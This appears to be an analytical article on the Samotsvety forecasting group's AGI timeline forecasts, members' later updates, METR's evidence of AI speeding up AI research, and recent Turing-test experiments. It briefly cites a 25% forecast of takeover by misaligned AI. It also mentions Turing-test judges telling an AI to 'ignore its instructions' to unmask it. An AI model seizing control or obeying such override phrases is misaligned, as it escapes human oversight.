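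The ratio matters more than the score, because people choose which questions to answer and some questions are harder. Kapur's score of 0.276 is worse than the median of 0.246 in Mann's row but 26% better than the median in Kapur's own row. All nine did better than the median in their own rows, by 28% on average.

These scores probably overstate the group's skill a little. The founders invited people because they had been accurate, and anyone picked for past results is likely to have had some good luck. The founders' second season is better evidence, because they had already formed their team when they won again, by a wider margin. Some other achievements are weaker evidence. For example, the group was fourth on the Insight Prediction leaderboard in September 2022 because of one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, as it acknowledges on its page.

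### What the record covers

Yagudin and colleagues cautioned in the 2023 forecast that the group's track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. The earliest fixed date in their AGI table, 2030, was seven years away, and the average median date was 18 years away.

Nobody knows how well forecasters' accuracy holds up over such long periods. Hadshar (2023) wrote in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that superforecasters stay more accurate than other people on technical subjects like AI, over long periods, or when events have no close precedent. Forecasting AGI involves all three difficulties. 80,000 Hours likewise warned that skill at forecasting current events might not extend to "long-term, radically novel events".

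The record suggests that the members can use probabilities sensibly. People who often said 95% when they should have said 70% would not have scores like those in the table. This is some reason to believe that they weren't wildly overconfident about AGI. It is much weaker evidence that their central dates were right, because those depend on their beliefs about AI, which the published scores barely test.

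Few of the achievements listed involve AI. Several members did well in tournaments about COVID-19. Cambeiro came first in one that IARPA ran, and Kapur came fourth in another. Only Alex Lyzhov's profile mentions taking part mainly in forecasts about AI, and Lyzhov did not contribute to the 2023 forecast.

### Lifland's case for giving the forecasts weight

Lifland argued that the members had studied the subject more than most people who forecast AI. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, though those short of time might only have skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five also had some expertise in AI.

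In the survey post, Lifland also ranked the sources to rely on when deferring to other people's forecasts of existential risk from AI:

1. Individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. A pooled forecast from superforecasters
4. Individual AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent much time on the question
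5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers, which deserve little weight

Lifland admitted to being biased about the order of the second and third, and was least sure about the fourth, which could have ranked as high as second. Lifland ranked Metaculus low mainly because of its incentives. Its users gain by making shallow forecasts on many questions, and Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast AI had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Anyone can also join Metaculus, whereas Samotsvety had selected its members. Lifland thought most of the surveyed researchers had incoherent views because they didn't consider it their job to predict what very powerful AI would do.

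This case is stronger for the survey's questions about risk than for those about dates. The ranking covers only forecasts of existential risk. Carlsmith's report is mostly about whether advanced AI would seek power and whether people could stop it, and a member could study it closely without learning much about how fast AI was improving.

Lifland's ranking also places Cotra above the group. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's personal forecast in 2022 was a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median date of 2040. Samotsvety's January forecast for AGI was almost the same for 2050 but about twice as high for 2030, at 31%. Someone who followed the ranking and treated the two milestones as equivalent would have put the chance for 2030 somewhat below 31%.

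A reader asked whether any answer from AI experts could change Lifland's mind. Lifland replied that lowering the 80% forecast for 2100 to 70% would take a survey in which experts with fairly coherent views put the chance at about 25%, or experts whose views were still incoherent put it at about 10%. Lifland hadn't thought about these thresholds for long, but they show that Lifland gave little weight to AI researchers' opinions.

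Yagudin gave more weight to researchers' views. In a recent survey of specialists in language processing, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field this century. This surprised Yagudin, who became somewhat more sceptical of early dates as a result. The group's pooled forecast therefore combined answers from people who disagreed about which outside evidence to trust.

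### Were they better than superforecasters?

Readers pressed Lifland on the claim that Samotsvety's forecasts deserved more weight than a pooled forecast from superforecasters. Lifland gave three pieces of evidence. The first was that Samotsvety's founders held three of the top four places on INFER, and no superforecaster had outperformed them. The other two were mistakes by superforecasters that Lifland had identified in advance.

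A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that it wouldn't, while Lifland gave 55%. Their Brier scores were about 1.4 and 0.6 (lower is better), so Lifland did much better, though he also thought an invasion was less likely than not. The other mistake was about the Delta variant of the coronavirus. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a weekly measure of daily cases would rise above 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would rise above 210,000. The measure peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence but still thought that 2% had been far too low.

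One commenter objected that the examples were hand-picked. Anyone can find a few obviously wrong forecasts, even from an excellent group, if there are enough to choose from. The commenter had been following the pandemic closely and remembered the Delta question as very easy, so it might be a poor measure of superforecasters' usual accuracy. A fair comparison would choose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

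Lifland agreed that such a comparison would be better and said the INFER results were the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. But superforecasters' predictions are mostly private. Lifland had looked at their public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days, and it showed only about five forecasts at a time, so there hadn't been many to pick from. Lifland said a tournament between Samotsvety, the superforecasters and any other interested teams would be exciting.

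Even the INFER results compare the founders only with the superforecasters who happened to use that site. They don't show how the founders would have done against a pooled forecast from many superforecasters, which is normally more accurate than most of the individuals in it. Lifland had ranked that kind of forecast third, below Samotsvety. This was a reasonable guess, but the evidence couldn't show whether it was right.

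### Pooling, diversity and effort

A commenter who was a superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, since nobody rewards them for researching every question in depth. The commenter pointed out that Metaculus and Good Judgment had more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts and a more diverse group of people than Samotsvety, but considered both advantages less important than getting well-calibrated forecasters to put in more effort. The commenter thought Samotsvety came close to the ideal on that.

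The lack of a sophisticated method for combining forecasts is not a serious problem here. Lifland noted that Metaculus's weighted forecast, which favours people with better records, was only slightly more accurate than its simple community forecast. On yes-or-no questions, their log scores at closing were 0.438 and 0.426 respectively (higher is better). Samotsvety's AGI answers were also moderate enough that every common way of averaging them gives nearly the same result.

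The lack of diversity matters more, and no formula can correct it. Eight people who have read the same report and discussed it may share a mistake that each would have been less likely to make alone. A larger platform may include someone who noticed the mistake. However, the dates that Metaculus's larger crowd forecast in October 2022 were close to Samotsvety's in January 2023.

Samotsvety and Metaculus did disagree about risk. Samotsvety's 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI was about ten times a Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe. When a reader asked why, another forecaster replied that Lifland alone was about as accurate on Metaculus as the community's combined forecast, despite answering a great many questions quickly. If the other members were as good, the group's combined forecast should be better than the community's. Lifland was more cautious, asking readers not to overestimate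 the precision of the group's numbers and to treat them as "a few data points among many".

### Who chose to take part

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend time forecasting it. Yagudin and colleagues acknowledged that members who find AI important or interesting might have been more likely to join the discussion. They added that almost the same people had taken part in the 2022 survey, but the same enthusiasts could have volunteered both times.

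Members who didn't take part could have changed the group's average only modestly. Samotsvety's membership page lists four people who took part in neither round: Sam Glover, Gregory Lewis, Chinmay Ingalagavi and a forecaster called belikewater. At least one of them may have joined later. If all four had answered in January 2023 and given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the average would have fallen from 31% to about 24%. The group would still have expected AGI much sooner than most forecasters did.

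Selection into the group is harder to assess. Samotsvety (2022) acknowledged a tilt towards effective altruism, but Lifland's separate figures for the five members from outside the movement were fairly close to the whole group's, so the movement's members alone are unlikely to explain the high figures. However, those five had also chosen to join and stay in a group that often discussed AI.

In its summary, 80,000 Hours says that Samotsvety's members knew more about AI than the superforecasters in another study, but were also "more selected to think AI is a big deal". Both descriptions are fair. People who think AGI is centuries away seldom spend weeks reading about it, so it is difficult to find forecasters who know the subject well and had no opinion about it beforehand.

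### How much Epoch's staff trusted it

Epoch AI's review provides the clearest measure of how other researchers valued Samotsvety's forecast. Eight Epoch AI staff weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled the weights to add up to 1 and averaged them.

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
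| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2022) | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

Samotsvety's average weight was 0.40, twice an equal share among the five sources. Five of the eight staff members trusted it most, while two preferred Cotra's forecast and one preferred Metaculus's. The weights only compare the sources with each other, so 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance that the forecast is right, and a source could come first even if the staff considered all five unreliable. Epoch AI asked readers not to take the numbers too literally.

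The weights also largely reflected reputation. Epoch AI said that most of its staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and had fairly high trust in their forecasting ability. That trust presumably rested on the same short-term record that Samotsvety had warned about, so the weights add little independent evidence that the record carries over to AGI.

The two organisations were also not entirely separate. Epoch had asked Samotsvety for the January forecast, and it thanked Yagudin for comments on the review. These ties make the weights less independent than an outside audit, though they don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, since researchers often ask the people whose work they summarise to check it. The review first appeared with the September figures, so the staff may have been weighting that earlier survey rather than the January forecast.

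The weights had little effect on the review's combined forecast. If all five sources had counted equally, the combined chance of AGI by 2030 would have been only about three percentage points lower. Cotra's and the researchers' figures for 2030 were well below Samotsvety's, but Metaculus's and Karnofsky's were close.

### The superforecasters' tournament

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AGI much later than Samotsvety did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months in 2022, and its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their reasons in teams. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median answers were 1% by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, compared with Samotsvety's 31%, 63% and 81%. However, they were forecasting whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and they stopped updating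 their answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey after the tournament allows a closer comparison, because it defined AGI in almost the same words as the FTX Foundation. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety's members had given it 32% by 2042. The difference in definitions therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. The superforecasters' answers weren't entirely consistent, though. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

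### Errors in later accounts

Many people know Samotsvety's forecast only from summaries, and several of these contain mistakes. The summary table in 80,000 Hours' review wrongly lists "Same definition as above" for both the tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety, referring to Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, which includes robotics. The superforecasters' figure comes from a question that replaced the robotics task with learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Samotsvety's 2023 definition required only an adversarial Turing test.

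The mistake makes the group's forecast look bolder than it was. A reader of the table would think its members gave AI about a one-in-four chance of assembling a complicated model car by 2029, as well as passing the Turing test and the exams.

Another mistake is to treat the spread among the forecasters' answers as the uncertainty of the date. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the group estimated a "50% probability of AGI by 2041 with a standard deviation of 9 years". The nine years are the spread among the eight forecasters' median dates in Yagudin and colleagues' table. It would have been zero if all eight had answered 2041, however unsure each of them was.

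Most readers would take the sentence to mean that the arrival date follows a bell curve centred on 2041. Such a curve is very different from what the group forecast:

| | Samotsvety's average | Bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 31% | 11% |
| Chance by 2050 | 63% | 84% |
| Chance by 2100 | 81% | Almost 100% |

The misreading makes AGI look much less likely in the 2020s than the members thought, and nearly certain by the end of the century. It also rules out AGI never arriving, which two of them considered at least 10% likely. A commenter on AISafety.info's article separately complained that an article about what "experts" think should explain what Samotsvety is and what credentials its forecasters have.

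*Timelines to Transformative AI* overgeneralises in describing superforecasters as generally more sceptical of early dates. A commenter replied that this holds for only some of them, since Samotsvety includes many superforecasters and expected AGI earlier than the experts did. The author had not known about the group's results and planned to include them in future work.

The most recent error is about when the group made its forecast. Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, a page updated in November 2026, reports that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their predictions in January 2026. The figures are from the group's January 2023 forecast, which gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Dilmegani also reports the first figure as a 10% chance "in 2026" rather than by 2026. The wrong date gives readers the impression that three years of new AI systems had not changed the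 forecasters' minds.

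## How have members changed their dates since 2023?

Samotsvety appears to have last forecast AGI as a group in Yagudin and colleagues' post of January 2023. Later dates come from individual members, or from other organisations that members have joined or founded. Eli Lifland's record is unusually detailed because he now forecasts AI progress for the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In 2021 his median date was 2060. It was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November, then moved earlier again in 2026.

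### Lifland's dates up to January 2026

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in which Lifland gave his past forecasts and, as far as he could remember, his reasons for them.

| Forecast made | Median date | Lifland's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | People in AI safety seemed biased towards early dates, or selected for them |
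| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Unsure, but probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Unsure, but partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | A draft forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better on research tasks |
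| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 or 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence of AI tools slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model's results, with his own adjustments |

The entries don't all describe the same milestone. The 2021 figure was for transformative AI, and the July 2022 figure seems to be too. By 2025, Lifland was forecasting "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is probably no easier to reach than transformative AI, so the switch is unlikely to explain why the dates moved earlier.

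The largest drop in the table, from 2050 to 2038, happened between July 2022 and January 2024. Both Samotsvety rounds and the release of ChatGPT fall within those 18 months. Lifland has no entry for January 2023, so the table doesn't show how far his date had moved by the time the group met.

Lifland's reasons for the two moves in 2024 are weak evidence, because he wrote them down later and said he had forgotten the details. The mid-2024 reason is also odd, because in 2021 he had discounted the opinions of people in AI safety on the grounds that the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. In mid-2024 he moved his own date partly because he had spent time with such people. They may have had good arguments, but Samotsvety's members had worried about this kind of influence when they discussed selection effects.

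One of those people was presumably Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and others. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060 and Kokotajlo's was 2029. By April 2025 the gap had narrowed from 31 years to three, almost entirely because Lifland had moved his. But Kokotajlo had also moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Lifland and Kokotajlo's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had worked separately.

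### Why his date moved later in 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a forecasting model whose median date for a "superhuman coder" was 2027 or 2028, depending on the version. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and for other methods that pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI.

The caution proved justified, as Lifland and his colleagues corrected the model that summer and then replaced it with one that gave even later dates. In January 2026, Lifland expected the automation of coding about 18 months later than the new model did. He expected TED-AI about 18 months earlier than the model did, because it left out AI's effects on chip development and the wider economy.

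Several newspapers then reported that *AI 2027* had delayed its predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, some of the articles compared the earlier most likely year with a new median, which is a different quantity. Some also presented a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Since April 2025, Lifland's forecast had moved four years later and Kokotajlo's somewhat less than three.

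FutureSearch, a forecasting company that compared the dates of well-known forecasters, found that the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also moved later during 2025. Peter Wildeford, the reader who had asked Lifland for the group's numbers in 2022, did too. Only one forecaster in the comparison moved earlier that year, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. So most of Lifland's changes of direction probably reflect news that everyone saw, rather than anything peculiar to him or his model.

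### The updates of April and August 2026

In 2026 the AI Futures Project mostly forecast a milestone it calls Automated Coder (AC). AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Lifland's median for AC from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which would put Lifland's around mid-2033.

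Kokotajlo and colleagues' main reason was that AI systems had improved at coding faster than they expected. Lifland now thought that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5. Sales were further evidence, with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research would come even sooner.

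By August, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. The chart in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shows how much the three authors still differed:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

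Lifland was the most sceptical of the three and by far the least certain. His probability that AGI will have arrived rises from 10% to 50% in under three years, then takes more than 40 years to reach 90%. Most of Samotsvety's 2023 forecasts also rose steeply at first and then slowly.

The August update relied most on a new method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

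The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it differ. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an internal survey. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method had made the figure too low. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates are kept the same, AC would arrive in September 2027 with an uplift of 4, or in about May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2.

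Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that this method gave similar dates to two others, based on task length and on AI companies' revenue. However, the AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote that the authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simplified version's results before setting his inputs for uplift, so the agreement is weaker evidence in his case.

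Lifland then placed his own median later than the model's, as he had in 2025. He expected the model still contained undiscovered mistakes, although fewer than its predecessor. The model also assumed that AI companies' training data would improve as fast as their algorithms, but he suspected that data might hold the companies back.

### METR's estimate and the November update

Less than three months later, the team made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. A SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

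That is a move of at least two years for Lifland. An SAR has to do a company's coding and also choose and interpret its experiments, so his August median for SAR was presumably no earlier than the January 2030 he gave for AC. The team also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That range probably covers the members' individual answers, in which case Lifland's was at least 35%.

The biggest influence was an investigation that METR published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese-language account, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It measured progress with an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions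 about how hard the tests are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR then tried to explain the acceleration and concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't account for it. Researchers said in interviews that AI now coded and monitored their experiments, so they tried more ideas. One researcher sometimes gave AI agents ten ideas at once. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

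Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a total between 1.3 and 3, and the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6 for AI alone.

A simulation based on *AI 2027* didn't reach a speedup of 1.7 until about April 2027, so AI seemed to be speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the team had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and found that AI's help with research lagged well behind the other measures. The team's forecasts had treated such a jump as unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026.

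The authors estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
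| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |

The results are close together, but this supports the forecast only modestly because several of the methods use information about the same company. The earliest date is the least robust. It comes from simulations that the model had given a very low probability, and the authors hadn't worked out why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to match an estimate of AI's effect in May 2026, the date moved later.

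Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic removed confidential details from the public report, saying they could help other developers speed up their research. METR said the removed material included most of the evidence it found most useful for its main conclusions. According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that a published chart supports the 1.9 figure, while there is much less public evidence for the 80% or 1.7 figures.

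### Two objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but soon became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR studied only how far AI can automate AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that this automation could happen soon. They doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. METR's investigation has no bearing on that dispute, so it supports the team's date for SAR much better than the team's date for TED-AI.

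Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from training its models. AI's share of the acceleration would then be smaller. If it were half instead of 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.45 instead of 1.7.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's views were closer to the team's. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50% and said that, without any effort to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thought that many people were reacting so strongly only because they had ignored what AI companies had been saying for months. That criticism partly fits Lifland, since he and his co-authors had given such statements little weight in April, and by November the team had moved most of the way towards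 the companies' position.

### Comparing the new dates with the 2023 forecast

Yagudin and colleagues defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, while AC and SAR depend on whether an AI company still needs its engineers or researchers. Lifland's dates for AC and SAR therefore can't show whether he has moved earlier or later than the group's 2041.

Lifland's forecast for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, can be roughly compared with the group's 2023 forecasts for AGI. Such an AI should also be able to hold its own in conversation against a well-informed person, apart from the quirks that the members were told to ignore, so anyone's date for TED-AI should be no earlier than their date for AGI in the 2023 sense. In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035. Only one of the eight forecasters in 2023 had given an earlier year, 2034, for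 the easier milestone. Even after a year of moving later, Lifland expected AGI sooner than most of the group had in 2023.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. In 2023, the members had to allow for the possibility of a war over Taiwan, a catastrophe or a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its authors hadn't agreed on whether to account for slowdowns. Some had explicitly ignored them, while the project's documents implied that the forecasts included them. The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

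The assumption raises the forecast, as the condition about catastrophe did in the 2022 survey. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make an SAR safe. If governments or companies do slow AI down, a late arrival won't show that the November forecast was wrong.

Even so, the increase since 2023 is too large for this assumption to explain easily. Drawing a straight line between each 2023 forecaster's 10% year and their probability for 2030 gives an average chance of AGI of about 19% by 2028. The team's lowest figure is 35%, for the harder milestone, and it would fall to 19% only if the chance of a slowdown that prevented TED-AI were about 46%. So Lifland is almost certainly more confident of AGI before 2028 than the group was on average in January 2023.

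### Sempere and the rest of the group

Nuño Sempere later founded Sentinel, a forecasting organisation. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Lifland also moved his date earlier, and the timing suggests that both were responding to some of the same news.

The size of the move is harder to interpret. "Superhuman AI" could mean anything from an SAR to a system well beyond TED-AI, and 2028 could be a median or the single most likely year, which are not necessarily the same. Sentinel's forecast may also differ from that of its founder, Sempere, so it can't show how far he has moved from his scepticism of January 2023.

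Lifland and Sempere are two of the ten people whom Yagudin and colleagues thanked in 2023, and they aren't a random sample. Both made forecasting their work, and Lifland works with people who expect AGI very soon. Members who work in finance or medicine have less reason to publish their dates each quarter, whether or not those dates have changed. The two most sceptical forecasters of 2023 are anonymous, so readers can't find out whether they have changed their minds since seeing ChatGPT's successors.

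## Can the forecasts be scored yet?

Nobody can score Samotsvety's AGI forecasts yet, because the earliest year for which the members gave a probability is 2030. As of December 2026, only some of the dates by which they saw a 10% chance of AGI have passed. AI has passed several Turing tests since 2023, but none as hard as the one in the group's definition of AGI. It has also improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the group's 31% chance of AGI by 2030 now looks more likely to be too low than too high.

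### The 10% dates

Three of the eight forecasters, F4 to F6, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025, and three more gave the same chance by 2026, which is nearly over. If AGI hasn't arrived, that should hardly surprise those six, since each gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't have by then.

Suppose a reader is equally inclined to trust F6's forecast and a rival forecast that gave AGI no chance of arriving by 2025. The year then ends without AGI, an outcome that had a 90% chance under F6's forecast and a 100% chance under the rival. By Bayes' rule, the reader's odds on F6 fall from 1 to 0.9, which lowers their trust from 50% to about 47%. The other forecasters' dates add very little, because they concern the same event.

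The years without AGI matter more for what the members should expect next. On average, they gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 31% chance by 2030, which leaves 21 percentage points for the years between. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 21 out of the remaining 90, or 23%, so a member who has learned nothing else since January 2023 should lower the 2030 forecast by about a quarter.

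### Turing tests since 2023

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without those instructions.

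Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, but picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 17% of the time. The ELIZA result shows that the judges were trying to tell people from machines and could do it when the machine was bad enough.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran longer games in Finnish. They set no time limit, and the 36 games took 30 to 100 minutes each. They had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than AI had done in English. In the final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the AI, and three were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided.

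| | 2023 definition | 15-minute test | Finnish test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not specified | 15 minutes | 30–100 minutes |
| Judges | Anyone who tries in good faith to unmask the AI | Paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's database |
| Human participants | Better than 95% of people on knowledge questions, with experts to consult | Paid online participants | The same volunteers |
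| Pass rule | At least half the judges rate the AI above at least a third of the humans | Judges do no better than chance, statistically | Judges do no better or worse than chance, statistically |

The Finnish games took a long time but involved little questioning. Judges asked about five questions on average while also answering someone else's. In the 15-minute test, a typical conversation had 22 messages. Both tests involved much less conversation than the two hours specified in the Metaculus question that the group adapted. The Finnish sample is also small. Judges were right in 17 of 33 decided cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35% and 69%, so they may have had some real ability that the experiment missed.

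More skilled judges would probably do better. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they typed something strange or tried a standard trick, such as telling the AI to ignore its instructions. The Finnish judges did worse than chance when they relied on style, often because they assumed colloquial Finnish came from a human.

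The transcripts contain clues that most judges overlooked. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute tests. The human judges had judged 55% of these pairs correctly, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, got 89% right. Longer conversations weren't consistently easier to judge, so more time alone might not help much.

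AI has done worse in other tests. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions closely, and only one participant mistook the AI for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes, and the researchers suggested this might explain why AI had passed shorter tests. But they tested GPT-4, which is much older than GPT-5. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested AI systems that converse in speech, and human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly. Samotsvety's definition doesn't specify whether the test must be in writing.

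*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects more broadly that passing the short tests only shows that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, in which people do poorly too. The 2023 definition is meant to avoid this problem by requiring better human participants, but none of these experiments had them. They used students, paid participants and volunteers, who had no experts to consult.

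Stronger human participants wouldn't necessarily make the AI easier to catch. One of the most reliable reasons that Jones and Bergen's judges gave for a verdict was that a participant didn't know something an AI would know. People who can consult experts would show fewer such gaps. But they might also answer difficult questions with a depth that exposes an AI's mistakes. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

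The pass rule is easier to compare. When each judge meets only one human, rating the AI above "at least a third" of the humans means choosing it over that one. The AI passes if at least half the judges choose it, as they did with both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In the Finnish test, 16 of 36 judges chose ChatGPT 5.2 with at least some confidence, two short of half. The three undecided judges also made a choice, so it would have passed if at least two of them had picked it.

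The rule becomes more lenient with several humans per judge. A judge who ranked one AI and three humans at random would put the AI above at least one human three times out of four.

So no published experiment meets the definition as written, mainly because of the human participants. AGI in this sense may still have arrived, because a system that could pass may exist untested. Interpreting the definition "in spirit", as instructed, makes the unusual word patterns that GPTZero detects less important, but it also makes a 15-minute chat with a stranger less impressive, because most readers wanted to know when AI would match people's abilities more generally.

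### AI's abilities in late 2026

METR measures those abilities by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

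A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, AI could do tasks of that length in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. Doing a year's work unaided isn't the same as passing the group's test, but many people would say that an AI that could do it met the spirit of the test.

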